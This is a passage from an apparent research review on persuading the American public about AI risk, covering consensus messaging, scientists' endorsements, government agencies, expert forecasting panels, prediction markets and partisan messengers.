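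The researchers did randomly assign information about the scientists. One group of participants read a paragraph about the long history of climate science before considering the levels of agreement. They were 2.4 points more convinced of human-caused climate change than the control group, and the effect appeared across political parties. A paragraph about the institutions that keep bias in check had no clear effect on belief. AI forecasting has no comparably long history to describe. The history of climate science may also have persuaded participants partly as direct evidence for climate change, because a theory that has survived for a long time is more likely to be true.

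### Do consensus messages work on conservatives?

Among Orchinik's respondents, Democrats believed in climate change far more than Republicans did, but belief in both parties rose with the level of scientific agreement. The researchers couldn't detect a difference between the parties in how much it rose. Republicans did tend to see the scientists who reject climate change as credible, which gave them a reason to discount the majority's view.

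International studies have produced conflicting results on whether consensus messages persuade conservatives. Većkalov and colleagues found that the message worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists. Orchinik and colleagues cite another 2024 analysis, covering 63 countries, in which Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found that a consensus message worked on liberals but not on other groups.

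Messages about scientific agreement could plausibly persuade conservatives either more or less than liberals. Conservatives tend to underestimate the agreement more, so more of the message is new to them, but they also tend to trust scientists less, so they may give it less weight. Which tendency matters more could vary with the country, the wording and the question. The average effect on belief is so small that researchers can easily get its direction wrong for a subgroup.

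Individuals varied more than parties did. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that greater agreement lowered belief for 26% of participants. When hypothetical agreement rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54%. A 2-point rise in agreement should raise belief by only half a point, and people don't use a 100-point scale that precisely, so random variation in their answers would produce many small falls. Near-unanimity may also look like a conspiracy to some people.

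### Consensus messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the gateway model to AI's benefits in two preregistered experiments and found that consensus messages made people think scientists agreed more. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI, more hope, more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The route through hope was stronger when people thought scientists work together effectively, and the route through beliefs was stronger when they didn't.

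These effects were indirect. The experiments randomly assigned the message, so they can show that it changed how much agreement people perceived. But the later links, from perceived agreement to hope and from hope to support, could partly arise because people who like AI also tend to think scientists like it. A warning would also have to work through worry instead of hope, and consensus messages barely raised worry in the climate experiments.

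### Could a consensus message about AI risk be true?

A message that claims scientific consensus has to be true, and AI researchers disagree about catastrophe far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk and another 4.0% were about keeping AI under human control. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs, while 5.1% of answers were complaints about hype.

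Karanam concludes that researchers are not very concerned about extinction, but the answers can't support that. Respondents gave only their greatest worry, not all their worries or any probabilities. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely and a flood of misinformation is 90% likely could reasonably name misinformation.

Probability surveys are a better basis for a consensus message about serious harm. For example, at least half of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought it more likely than not that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

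In the same survey, at least half of the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity at 5% or less, even if AI progresses rapidly. An honest communicator could therefore tell the public that experts consider such a catastrophe unlikely. "Most experts think there is some risk" is presumably true as well, but it's so vague that people could take it to mean almost any number.

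Telling people about a modest expert majority can also lower their belief in a claim if they had assumed a larger one. If Orchinik's estimate of a quarter of a point of belief per point of agreement held for AI, telling people that 60% of experts accept a claim would raise belief by about 5 points in someone who had assumed 40% and lower it by about 5 points in someone who had assumed 80%. A communicator who wants to use a 60% majority on AI therefore first needs to know what the public already assumes. Researchers have tested a majority of only 65% on nuclear power, in an experiment that also cited each party's own supporters.

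Climate scientists also have established ways of finding out what their field thinks. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has ways of producing evidence and is starting to develop ways of summarising it, but has no way of forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to lead that work. A statement from the conference would carry more authority than a survey that a few hundred people chose to answer, but it would also invite suspicion that the companies employing many AI researchers had influenced it.

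### What happens when scientists take sides

In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Floyd Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the world's most prestigious scientific journals.

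The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

| Statement people rated | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

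All four falls in trust among Trump supporters are statistically significant, while the only significant gain among Biden supporters is the 0.11. Trump supporters lost a great deal of trust in the journal and a little in scientists in general, and Biden supporters gained almost no trust in the journal. The endorsement didn't detectably change anyone's view of which candidate would handle the pandemic or use science better.

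Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests didn't change significantly.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. Before rating the statement in that row, everyone read a claim attributed to *Nature* that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change, and Zhang reminded the first group of the journal's endorsement. Trump supporters in that group trusted the journal much less, but they were about as likely as other Trump supporters to believe in human-caused climate change. Given the margin of error, belief fell by at most about 0.14 standard deviations.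 Most of them had probably made up their minds about climate change years earlier, so the journal's reputation had little effect. Distrust might reduce belief more for an AI forecast that people haven't heard before. It can also keep people from reading a forecast they would have believed.

Zhang's results suggest that the endorsement reduced trust because it told people something new. Before showing the texts, he asked people how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. If the text had merely put people in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally. AI scientists could therefore lose more trust by endorsing a candidate than climate scientists would, since until recently the public has seen them as much less political.

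Scientists seem to lose less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who argued for policies lost little or no credibility. The same is probably true of an AI researcher who calls for safety testing, particularly as the testing proposals in the dial-test groups appealed to both conservatives and liberals. A researcher who calls for "more regulation" risks losing more credibility, because the parties already disagree about that.

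Scientists may also lose trust if people think they have something to gain. *Funders’ focus on impact ‘making scientists seem less credible’* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reported a British and Swedish survey in which people appeared to trust scientists less than business people and campaigners. According to the headline, the cause is funders' pressure on researchers to show that their work has an impact. The result conflicts with the American polls that ranked scientists first and may not apply to the United States.

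*Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that the link between ideology and trust was stronger for some scientific occupations than for others. An experimenter who attributes an AI forecast to "scientists" should probably say which kind.

### Can a government agency persuade both parties?

The best evidence on agencies comes from the pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. The experiments compared endorsements by well-known people with official guidance and with plain facts about the disease and the vaccines. Guidance and facts didn't always work, but when they did, they moved Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts.

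In two of the experiments, each with over 30,000 people, some respondents saw mask guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Baxter-King and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the parties in how the guidance affected views about masks. But the effects in this research were generally small, so a 5-point difference could be as large as the effect itself. The comparison group saw no guidance, so the experiments also can't separate the effect of the CDC's name from the effect of its advice.

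Another of the ten experiments did vary the messenger. In September 2021, 8,710 unvaccinated people read about a conversation in which a friend, a doctor or the CDC explained how contagious the Delta variant was. They then said how likely they were to get vaccinated. The effects did not differ significantly between the parties in this experiment or in the other four on factual information. The experiment therefore gives no sign that Republicans reacted against the CDC's name more than Democrats did.

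However, that experiment included only unvaccinated people, so it could easily understate how differently the two parties see a federal agency. Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then had resisted months of appeals from Democratic leaders, and may have had little in common with other Democrats.

Politicians were less able than agencies to persuade both parties. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine in October 2020 made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that authorities are more persuasive when they are not openly political figures. A forecast signed by an agency's technical staff should therefore be more likely to persuade both parties than the same forecast announced by a president.

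We found no comparable American experiment on AI. The Chinese study of mock social media posts showed some participants a message about an AI risk and attributed it to the government, but its data were published without findings. Sabherwal and Sparkman's studies included government bodies and AI policies, and government support had less effect than support from scientists or the public. But they tested "government" as a whole, and people may think better of a specialist agency.

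### Does it matter who is president?

An agency that had credibility with both parties in 2021 may have lost it since. After Trump returned to office, Democrats and Republicans switched positions on whether the government could regulate AI, and did much the same on American science. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about two-thirds of Democrats thought the United States was losing ground to other countries in scientific achievement, 28 points more than in 2023, when Biden was president. A third of Republicans thought so, down 12 points from 2023. Republicans had been 7 points more likely than Democrats to hold this view in 2023, and were now 33 points less likely.

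This doesn't prove that people believe official information less when the other party is in power, because the question was about the country's scientific performance. Democrats may have been reacting to events. In early 2026, the University of Florida's *Support for scientific funding doesn’t have to be partisan* (2026) noted that federal science agencies had faced sweeping budget cuts. Someone could believe everything an agency said and still think that cuts to the agency's budget were causing the country to fall behind.

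The Florida research also found that distrust of agencies such as the CDC and the National Science Foundation had less to do with ideology than with "scientific populism", a hostility to scientific elites that exists in both parties. If that is right, a change of president would do little to win over the agencies' most determined critics.

An experimenter could approximate randomly assigning the president if an agency had made the same statement about AI under both Biden and Trump. The experimenter could truthfully tell half the respondents that the agency made the statement under Biden, and tell the rest that it did so under Trump. If the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' responses differed greatly between the two versions, that would show that people were judging the president more than the agency.

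### AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. No known experiment has tested whether the public believes these institutes or the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report*, so any claim that either would persuade both American parties is extrapolated from evidence about other messengers.

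An AI safety institute is most like the CDC in the pandemic experiments, because both are technical bodies within a government. But most Americans had known of the CDC for years by 2020, and few are likely to have heard of an AI safety institute. People have no record to distrust when an agency is unfamiliar, but they may judge it by their opinion of the government that runs it.

The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the UN's climate panel, which inspired it. Ninety-six experts wrote its first full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Americans seem to like the idea of such a body. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), international scientific organisations were among the top choices for who should determine how advanced AI develops, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations,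 while the companies building AI came fourth. However, people might want a body to make decisions without believing its forecasts, and the climate panel's reports have not ended the partisan divide over climate change in the United States.

An experimenter could truthfully attribute the same finding from the report either to 96 AI experts or to a report whose advisers included nominees of the UN and the EU. This would be an unusually clean test of whether the source affects persuasion. Republicans trust the EU much less than Democrats do, so the second description might well persuade fewer Republicans than the first.

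## Do forecasting panels and betting markets escape partisan distrust?

Betting markets haven't yet divided Republicans from Democrats, but neither party trusts them much. In an April 2026 poll, about three-quarters of each party doubted that the companies running the markets could stop bad actors. No known poll breaks down trust in forecasting panels by party. Researchers have attributed the same forecast of the 2024 presidential election to different sources, but no known experiment has attributed the same AI risk forecast to a panel, a market, an opinion poll and a lone expert.

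There are still good reasons to hope that people would trust panels and markets more than a company or a politician. A panel's estimate has no single author for people to dislike. Someone who bets on a forecast loses money if it is wrong, so people should be more sincere when they bet than when they give interviews. A listener who accepts these arguments should expect few false alarms from either source and so take their warnings seriously. Whether panels and markets deserve that confidence depends on how they produce their forecasts.

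### How a panel arrives at a number

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, the monthly panel that produces the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute usually reports each group's median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5%, and it stays there however high the top answer is. The average is about 22%, almost entirely because of the 90% answer.

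Combining answers also cancels out errors that differ from person to person. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But combining can't cancel an error that everybody shares. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as reliable as this many independent ones:

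n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In both 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered LEAP's question about AI's impact on society. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent forecasters. A conservative who suspects that people in AI all think alike could therefore reasonably find the panel's size unconvincing.

The choice of forecasters seems to affect accuracy more than the method of combining their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters and found that using an elite crowd improved accuracy much more than switching between the two methods, even though the weaker crowd was three times as large. An organiser who wants both parties to trust a panel might recruit forecasters from both, but would have to do so without losing accuracy.

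### What the panels predict

The ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, supplies most of the risk forecasts that a communicator could quote. Besides its 2050 figures, this wave, from May and June 2026, includes forecasts for 2030 and 2100 of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The chance by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

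Both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel also thought that if a smaller AI disaster happens, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2035. If the condition means a disaster by 2050, which the median expert thought 62% likely, the overall chance of one by 2035 is about 31%. The forecast could easily be misquoted as a 50% chance of disaster by 2035.

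The same people are fairly hopeful about AI. In the eighth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth and latest wave, which ran in June and July 2026 and covered AI's benefits. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, but 500,000 if it progresses rapidly.

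A communicator should probably mention this optimism. People who suspect that forecasters always raise the alarm would learn that these ones don't, which makes their warnings stronger evidence. But anyone who already thinks the panel is too close to the industry may take the optimism as proof.

### How accurate have they been?

The tournament included 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

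| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each question, experts gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid progress in AI drove all four results, so together they provide little more evidence than one would, and the fair ratio may be closer to 3 to 1. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, so the forecasters weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

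Communicators have to be careful when they praise the forecasters' record. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. So a communicator who says "these people have an outstanding record, and they think the risk is 5%" implies a connection between accuracy and risk estimates that the tournament didn't find.

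In 2022, superforecasters were much more sceptical than experts about AI progress, but they no longer are. In LEAP, they give a major harm event by 2050 a higher probability than experts do. They also expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner. LEAP defines this as affordable AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Dates like these seem to have little effect on the public, though.

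Forecasters may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

### How a market arrives at a number

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* gives the example of a contract that pays $100 if Hillary Clinton wins the 2016 election. If traders care only about the average payout and value the contract at $60, they must think she has a 60% chance. Anyone who thinks her chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower can expect to profit by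 betting against her.

It takes little money to change the apparent probability in a market that few people have put money into. On Manifold, a site with thousands of small markets, traders buy from software that holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains that the price of a yes share is the number of no shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares. If the pool holds 100 of each, the price is 0.50, or 50%. A trader who then spends 10 units of the site's currency on yes shares moves the price to about 55%. If the pool held 10,000 of each, the same change would take 1,000 units.

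### Why a market can't price extinction

A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity is worthless even to someone who is sure that will happen, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Traders can profit only by betting against extinction, so the price should be close to zero however great the real danger is.

Long-range markets on lesser disasters fail instead because they tie up traders' money for decades. Suppose a yes share pays $1 at the end of 2050 if the smaller AI disaster in LEAP's question has happened, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over 24 years, 39 cents would grow to $1, so a certain dollar in 2050 is worth 39 cents today. A trader who agrees with the experts' 62% should pay at most 24 cents for a yes share (0.62 × 39) and 15 cents for a no share (0.38 × 39). A no share costs a dollar minus the price of a yes share, so this trader would bet against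 the disaster only if the yes price rose above 85 cents, and wouldn't bet at all between 24 and 85 cents.

At any price between 24 and 85 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 62% has no reason to trade. Observers could therefore read the price as a 30% or 80% chance for years without better-informed traders correcting it. A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, but that wouldn't help in markets on extinction.

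Existing AI markets mostly avoid such questions. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis by a self-described market optimist, who found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million traded on questions such as which lab would have the top model on a given date. The writer thought these markets weren't good enough to help anyone make a decision about AI. The writer also runs a company that provides AI forecasters, a rival to the markets, but the rest of the data supports a similar conclusion. About 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the two dominant platforms, is on sport. Kalshi once ran the kind of regular public-health markets that academics had asked for, and they attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave German COVID cases a 3% chance of passing a threshold that they went on to pass.

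### What Republicans and Democrats think of betting markets

Most Americans have no settled view of prediction markets because they barely know them. In an Ipsos poll conducted for the American Institute for Boys and Men in February and March 2026, 21% of adults were at least somewhat familiar with the platforms and 42% had never heard of them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* (2026). Axios' *Prediction markets more like gambling than investing, Americans say* (2026) adds that 61% considered trading on them closer to gambling and 8% closer to investing.

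The most relevant poll, Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading*, surveyed 2,000 registered voters in April 2026 and found that 56% didn't trust markets to predict events accurately. Scripps News gives no party figures for that question, but 75% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats didn't trust the platforms to stop bad actors. Answers differed much more by age, with two-thirds of Generation Z trusting the markets' predictions, compared with 44% of all respondents.

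Navigator Research's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a survey of 1,000 registered voters from the same month, separated supporters of Trump's MAGA movement from other Republicans.

| Answer | MAGA Republicans | Other Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot or some about prediction markets | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Bet on them frequently or sometimes | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Thought they should be legal | 57% | 46% | 54% |

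Democrats fall between the two kinds of Republican on betting and legality, so there is no simple party divide. Both surveys recruited people who had volunteered for online polls, and their results probably overstate how familiar the public is with betting markets. In the Ipsos poll, only 3% of respondents had used Kalshi in the past six months.

The industry's polls also show agreement between the parties, but on easier questions. Kalshi's *Nationwide Survey Results* found that 75% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought Americans should be able to invest in specific outcomes, such as a change in the price of gold or the result of an election. Someone can think a bet should be legal without believing the odds. *Voters favor federal oversight of prediction markets* (Mueller 2026), published by Semafor, reported that more voters in each party preferred federal to state oversight in polls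 commissioned by an industry coalition.

LEAP's forecasts could easily be used to test whether the name of a panel reduces partisan distrust. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A researcher could therefore truthfully attribute that forecast to AI experts for some respondents and to superforecasters for others. Few respondents are likely to know what a superforecaster is, so a third group should read a short explanation of the superforecasters' record.

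### How people misread probabilities

People can misunderstand a forecast even when they trust its source. The best evidence comes from elections, where forecasters can present the same forecast as a candidate's expected share of the vote or as the chance of winning. For example, an expected vote share of 52% with a standard error of 2 points means about an 84% chance of winning, because a tie is one standard error away.

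*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested two forecast formats, the chance of winning and the expected vote share, on 4,151 Americans. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leading candidate would win. About 1 in 10 mistook a probability for a vote share, but people rarely made the opposite mistake. The paper also found that in a game that simulated elections, people voted less as the forecast moved away from 50–50.

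The election analyst Nate Silver objected that the experiment showed people were underconfident after seeing a probability. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman found no support for this in the paper. He also compared the experiment with others by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who disputed the conclusion about turnout but had found a similar misreading. In one, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed that her forecast vote share was 60.5%, when it was 52.6%. People who saw the vote share underestimated her chance of winning. Gelman was unsure whether any of this affects real turnout, and Urminsky and Shen's test was too small to settle it.

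Some people may similarly misread an AI risk forecast, taking "a 62% chance" to mean that 62% of experts expect the event. LEAP's first report also confused the two. Members had estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually judge AI progress up to 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that the report presented these estimates as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a person who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute has since revised both the report and its announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

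Probabilities also leave room for wishful thinking. Westwood and colleagues suggest that a 60% chance may seem high or low to people depending on whether they want the event to happen. *When polls disagree* describes a survey experiment before the 2016 election in which people found polls more credible when their preferred candidate was leading. If people treat AI forecasts the same way, a Republican who agrees with Trump that America mustn't slow down has a motive to doubt a high estimate of the risk, even one from an anonymous crowd.

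### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit how unsure they are, but there is little evidence on whether this happens with AI or election forecasts. Yang et al. (2024) ran three experiments with simulated presidential forecasts on a professional-looking website, varying the odds, the winner and the way the site showed uncertainty. Trust over time was highest with text summaries and with quantile dotplots, which show the range of possible results as dots, though partisans differed. Because the experiments compared ways of showing uncertainty, we can't tell from them whether people would have trusted a bare number more.

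Participants in those experiments also saw who won and could compare that with the forecast. Nobody can do this with a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. A panel can still show its uncertainty by giving two figures, 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, whereas a market usually gives a single price. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* notes that markets have no standard measure of uncertainty like a poll's margin of error, so a price based on a handful of trades can look as precise as one based on millions.

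### Whose markets are they?

Markets may have avoided a partisan divide only because most people don't know who is behind them. Donald Trump Jr. advises both Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, and his venture capital firm has invested in Polymarket, according to The Intercept's *These Apps Let You Bet on Deportations and Famine*. Federal regulators have largely dropped their cases against both companies since his father returned to office. Kalshi has also hired a former campaign manager for Barack Obama as a policy adviser, according to Undark.

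Polymarket's posts give Democrats a more direct reason for distrust. Shortly before New York's 2025 mayoral election, it ran an advertisement with an AI-generated picture of the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, in tears and a headline saying his odds had collapsed. The Intercept points out that his odds had not collapsed, even on Polymarket. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* describes false or misleading Polymarket posts about Mamdani and the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar, and another post claiming that Minnesota was about to lose a seat in Congress because Trump had deported so many people. The Department of Homeland Security spread that post before Polymarket deleted it.

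Kalshi has also made false claims, including one about talks to buy Greenland. Its spokesperson told Axios that such errors are rare and happen when the company rushes and relies on inaccurate sources. The spokesperson contrasted them with "making up news for 'fun'". Polymarket didn't comment.

A betting market's users may lean toward one party. The pollster Morris, in *Why we trust real polls over prediction markets*, describes Polymarket's users as disproportionately young, male and Republican-leaning. Traders have a financial reason to set their politics aside, but a suspicious Democrat might not believe that they do.

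Betting markets' media partnerships may also add to partisan distrust. Kalshi's odds appear on CNN and CNBC, and Polymarket has a deal with Yahoo Finance. A Republican who distrusts CNN may distrust the odds it shows, while a Democrat may distrust the same odds because of Trump Jr.

### Can someone buy a forecast?

Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation in 817 Manifold markets. In each one, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

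This was surprising because earlier researchers had mostly expected other traders to undo any manipulation quickly. In a 1998 study of racetrack betting, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their small price changes lasted because the new prices still looked plausible, and that a much larger change might have fooled fewer people.

Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders and more activity, or when another platform offered odds on the same question. A long-range market on AI catastrophe would probably have few traders and no equivalent on another platform. A 5-point shift would also double a forecast of 5%. An AI company trying to look safe, or a campaigner trying to frighten people, could therefore change the apparent risk quite cheaply.

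A single trader can distort prices even in a big market. During the 2012 presidential election, one trader on the Irish platform Intrade made a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks. Undark reports that other traders couldn't overcome the effect on the price, whether or not the trader meant to manipulate it.

People who see only the price can't tell that any of this has happened. In *Prediction Laundering*, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Polymarket and interviewed 27 people about it. They argue that the site turns guesses, hedges and huge individual bets into one percentage that looks like a neutral consensus. A hedge is a bet to offset a possible loss elsewhere, so it needn't reflect what the bettor expects. With so few interviews, the study can show how this happens but not how many people are misled.

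### What the markets' defenders say

The economist David Rothschild argues that prejudice and ignorance among traders needn't matter, because well-informed traders can move the price to where it should be and profit from a manipulator's losses. But they need enough money to do this, as Rothschild's own research with Rajiv Sethi on the Romney trader shows.

Forecasting panels and betting markets have a good record on accuracy overall. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) recounts that prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets beat polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically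 biased in some highly consequential areas.

Nechepurenko argues that the most visible platform in 2024 made the least accurate forecasts. The Intercept cites a study of that year's campaign in which, over the last five weeks, political markets beat chance 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limits how much people can bet. A journalist who chooses a market because readers will recognise it may therefore pick the least accurate one.

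Sethi thinks markets can be especially valuable when history is a poor guide, which makes his argument the one best suited to AI. He points out that traders foresaw Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race while Biden was still denying it. But that question was settled within months and attracted a great deal of money. A market on whether a government will block an AI model's release by next summer could have both advantages, and the winners could collect their winnings, which they couldn't do in a market on human extinction.

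## Does a messenger from the audience's own side work better?

People trust messengers from their own party more than messengers from the other party, but they are only slightly more likely to believe what they say. There is weaker evidence that a messenger who breaks with his own side is especially convincing, as some campaigners hope. Nearly all of the research is on solar geoengineering, nuclear power, vaccines, immigration and elections rather than AI. No known experiment has shown people the same AI risk forecast with and without the name of a politician or religious leader.

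### Sharing an identity and breaking ranks

A campaigner who wants "a trusted conservative voice" to warn about AI often combines two strategies: matching the messenger to the audience and choosing an unexpected messenger. The table shows who might warn a Republican audience that AI could cause a catastrophe.

| | Listeners expect the warning | Listeners don't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Republican messenger | A senator known for attacking technology companies | A Trump ally who has opposed slowing AI down |
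| Democratic messenger | A senator who campaigns for AI regulation | A governor who is courting AI companies' investment |

Suppose a Republican listener thinks there is a 5% chance the danger is real. He expects the Democratic senator to warn 80% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it isn't, so her warning should raise his belief to 9.5%. He expects the Trump ally to warn only 20% of the time if it is real and 4% if it isn't, so that warning should raise his belief to 21%. The ally's warning moves him further only because it is more surprising, so if he thought the Democratic governor equally reluctant to warn, her warning should move him just as far.

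A messenger who disagrees with their own party can also lose most of the advantage of sharing it with the audience, because listeners may decide that a Republican who talks like a Democrat isn't much of a Republican.

A politician can break with their party over AI only if the party has a position on it. *How new issues become polarized* describes AI policy between 2017 and 2022 as an area where the parties could work together, with signs of growing division since. By September 2026, Trump opposed slowing AI, but about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. A Republican politician who warns about AI therefore disagrees with the president but agrees with much of the party.

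### The pope, the senator and the investor

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Republican Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who invests in AI. A reader of that summary could easily assume that the voters knew who was speaking, and conclude that they preferred the pope and the senator as messengers.

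In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) removed the speakers' names so that people would judge only the words. The table gives the results for American voters as a whole.

| Author, hidden from voters | Claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
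| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | America should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The survey therefore can't show a messenger effect. It doesn't show much about the messages' persuasiveness either, because Toscano and Stone measured whether people agreed with each statement, not whether reading it changed their minds. It is also much easier to agree that engineers should have morals than that AI is undermining America. None of the five statements forecasts a harm from AI.

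A proper test would show everyone Hawley's statement, with his name on it for a random half, and compare the two halves within each party. Democrats might well agree with an attack on a "rich and powerful elite" until they learned that a Republican had made it.

In the survey's one experiment with party labels, Toscano and Stone asked voters whether a policy position would make them more or less likely to support a candidate for Congress, and randomly varied the position and the candidate's party. One of the positions was support for laws limiting state regulation of AI, a policy that Republican leaders had twice tried and failed to get through Congress. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters from both parties reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who held this position. Elsewhere, voters did not penalize them for it.

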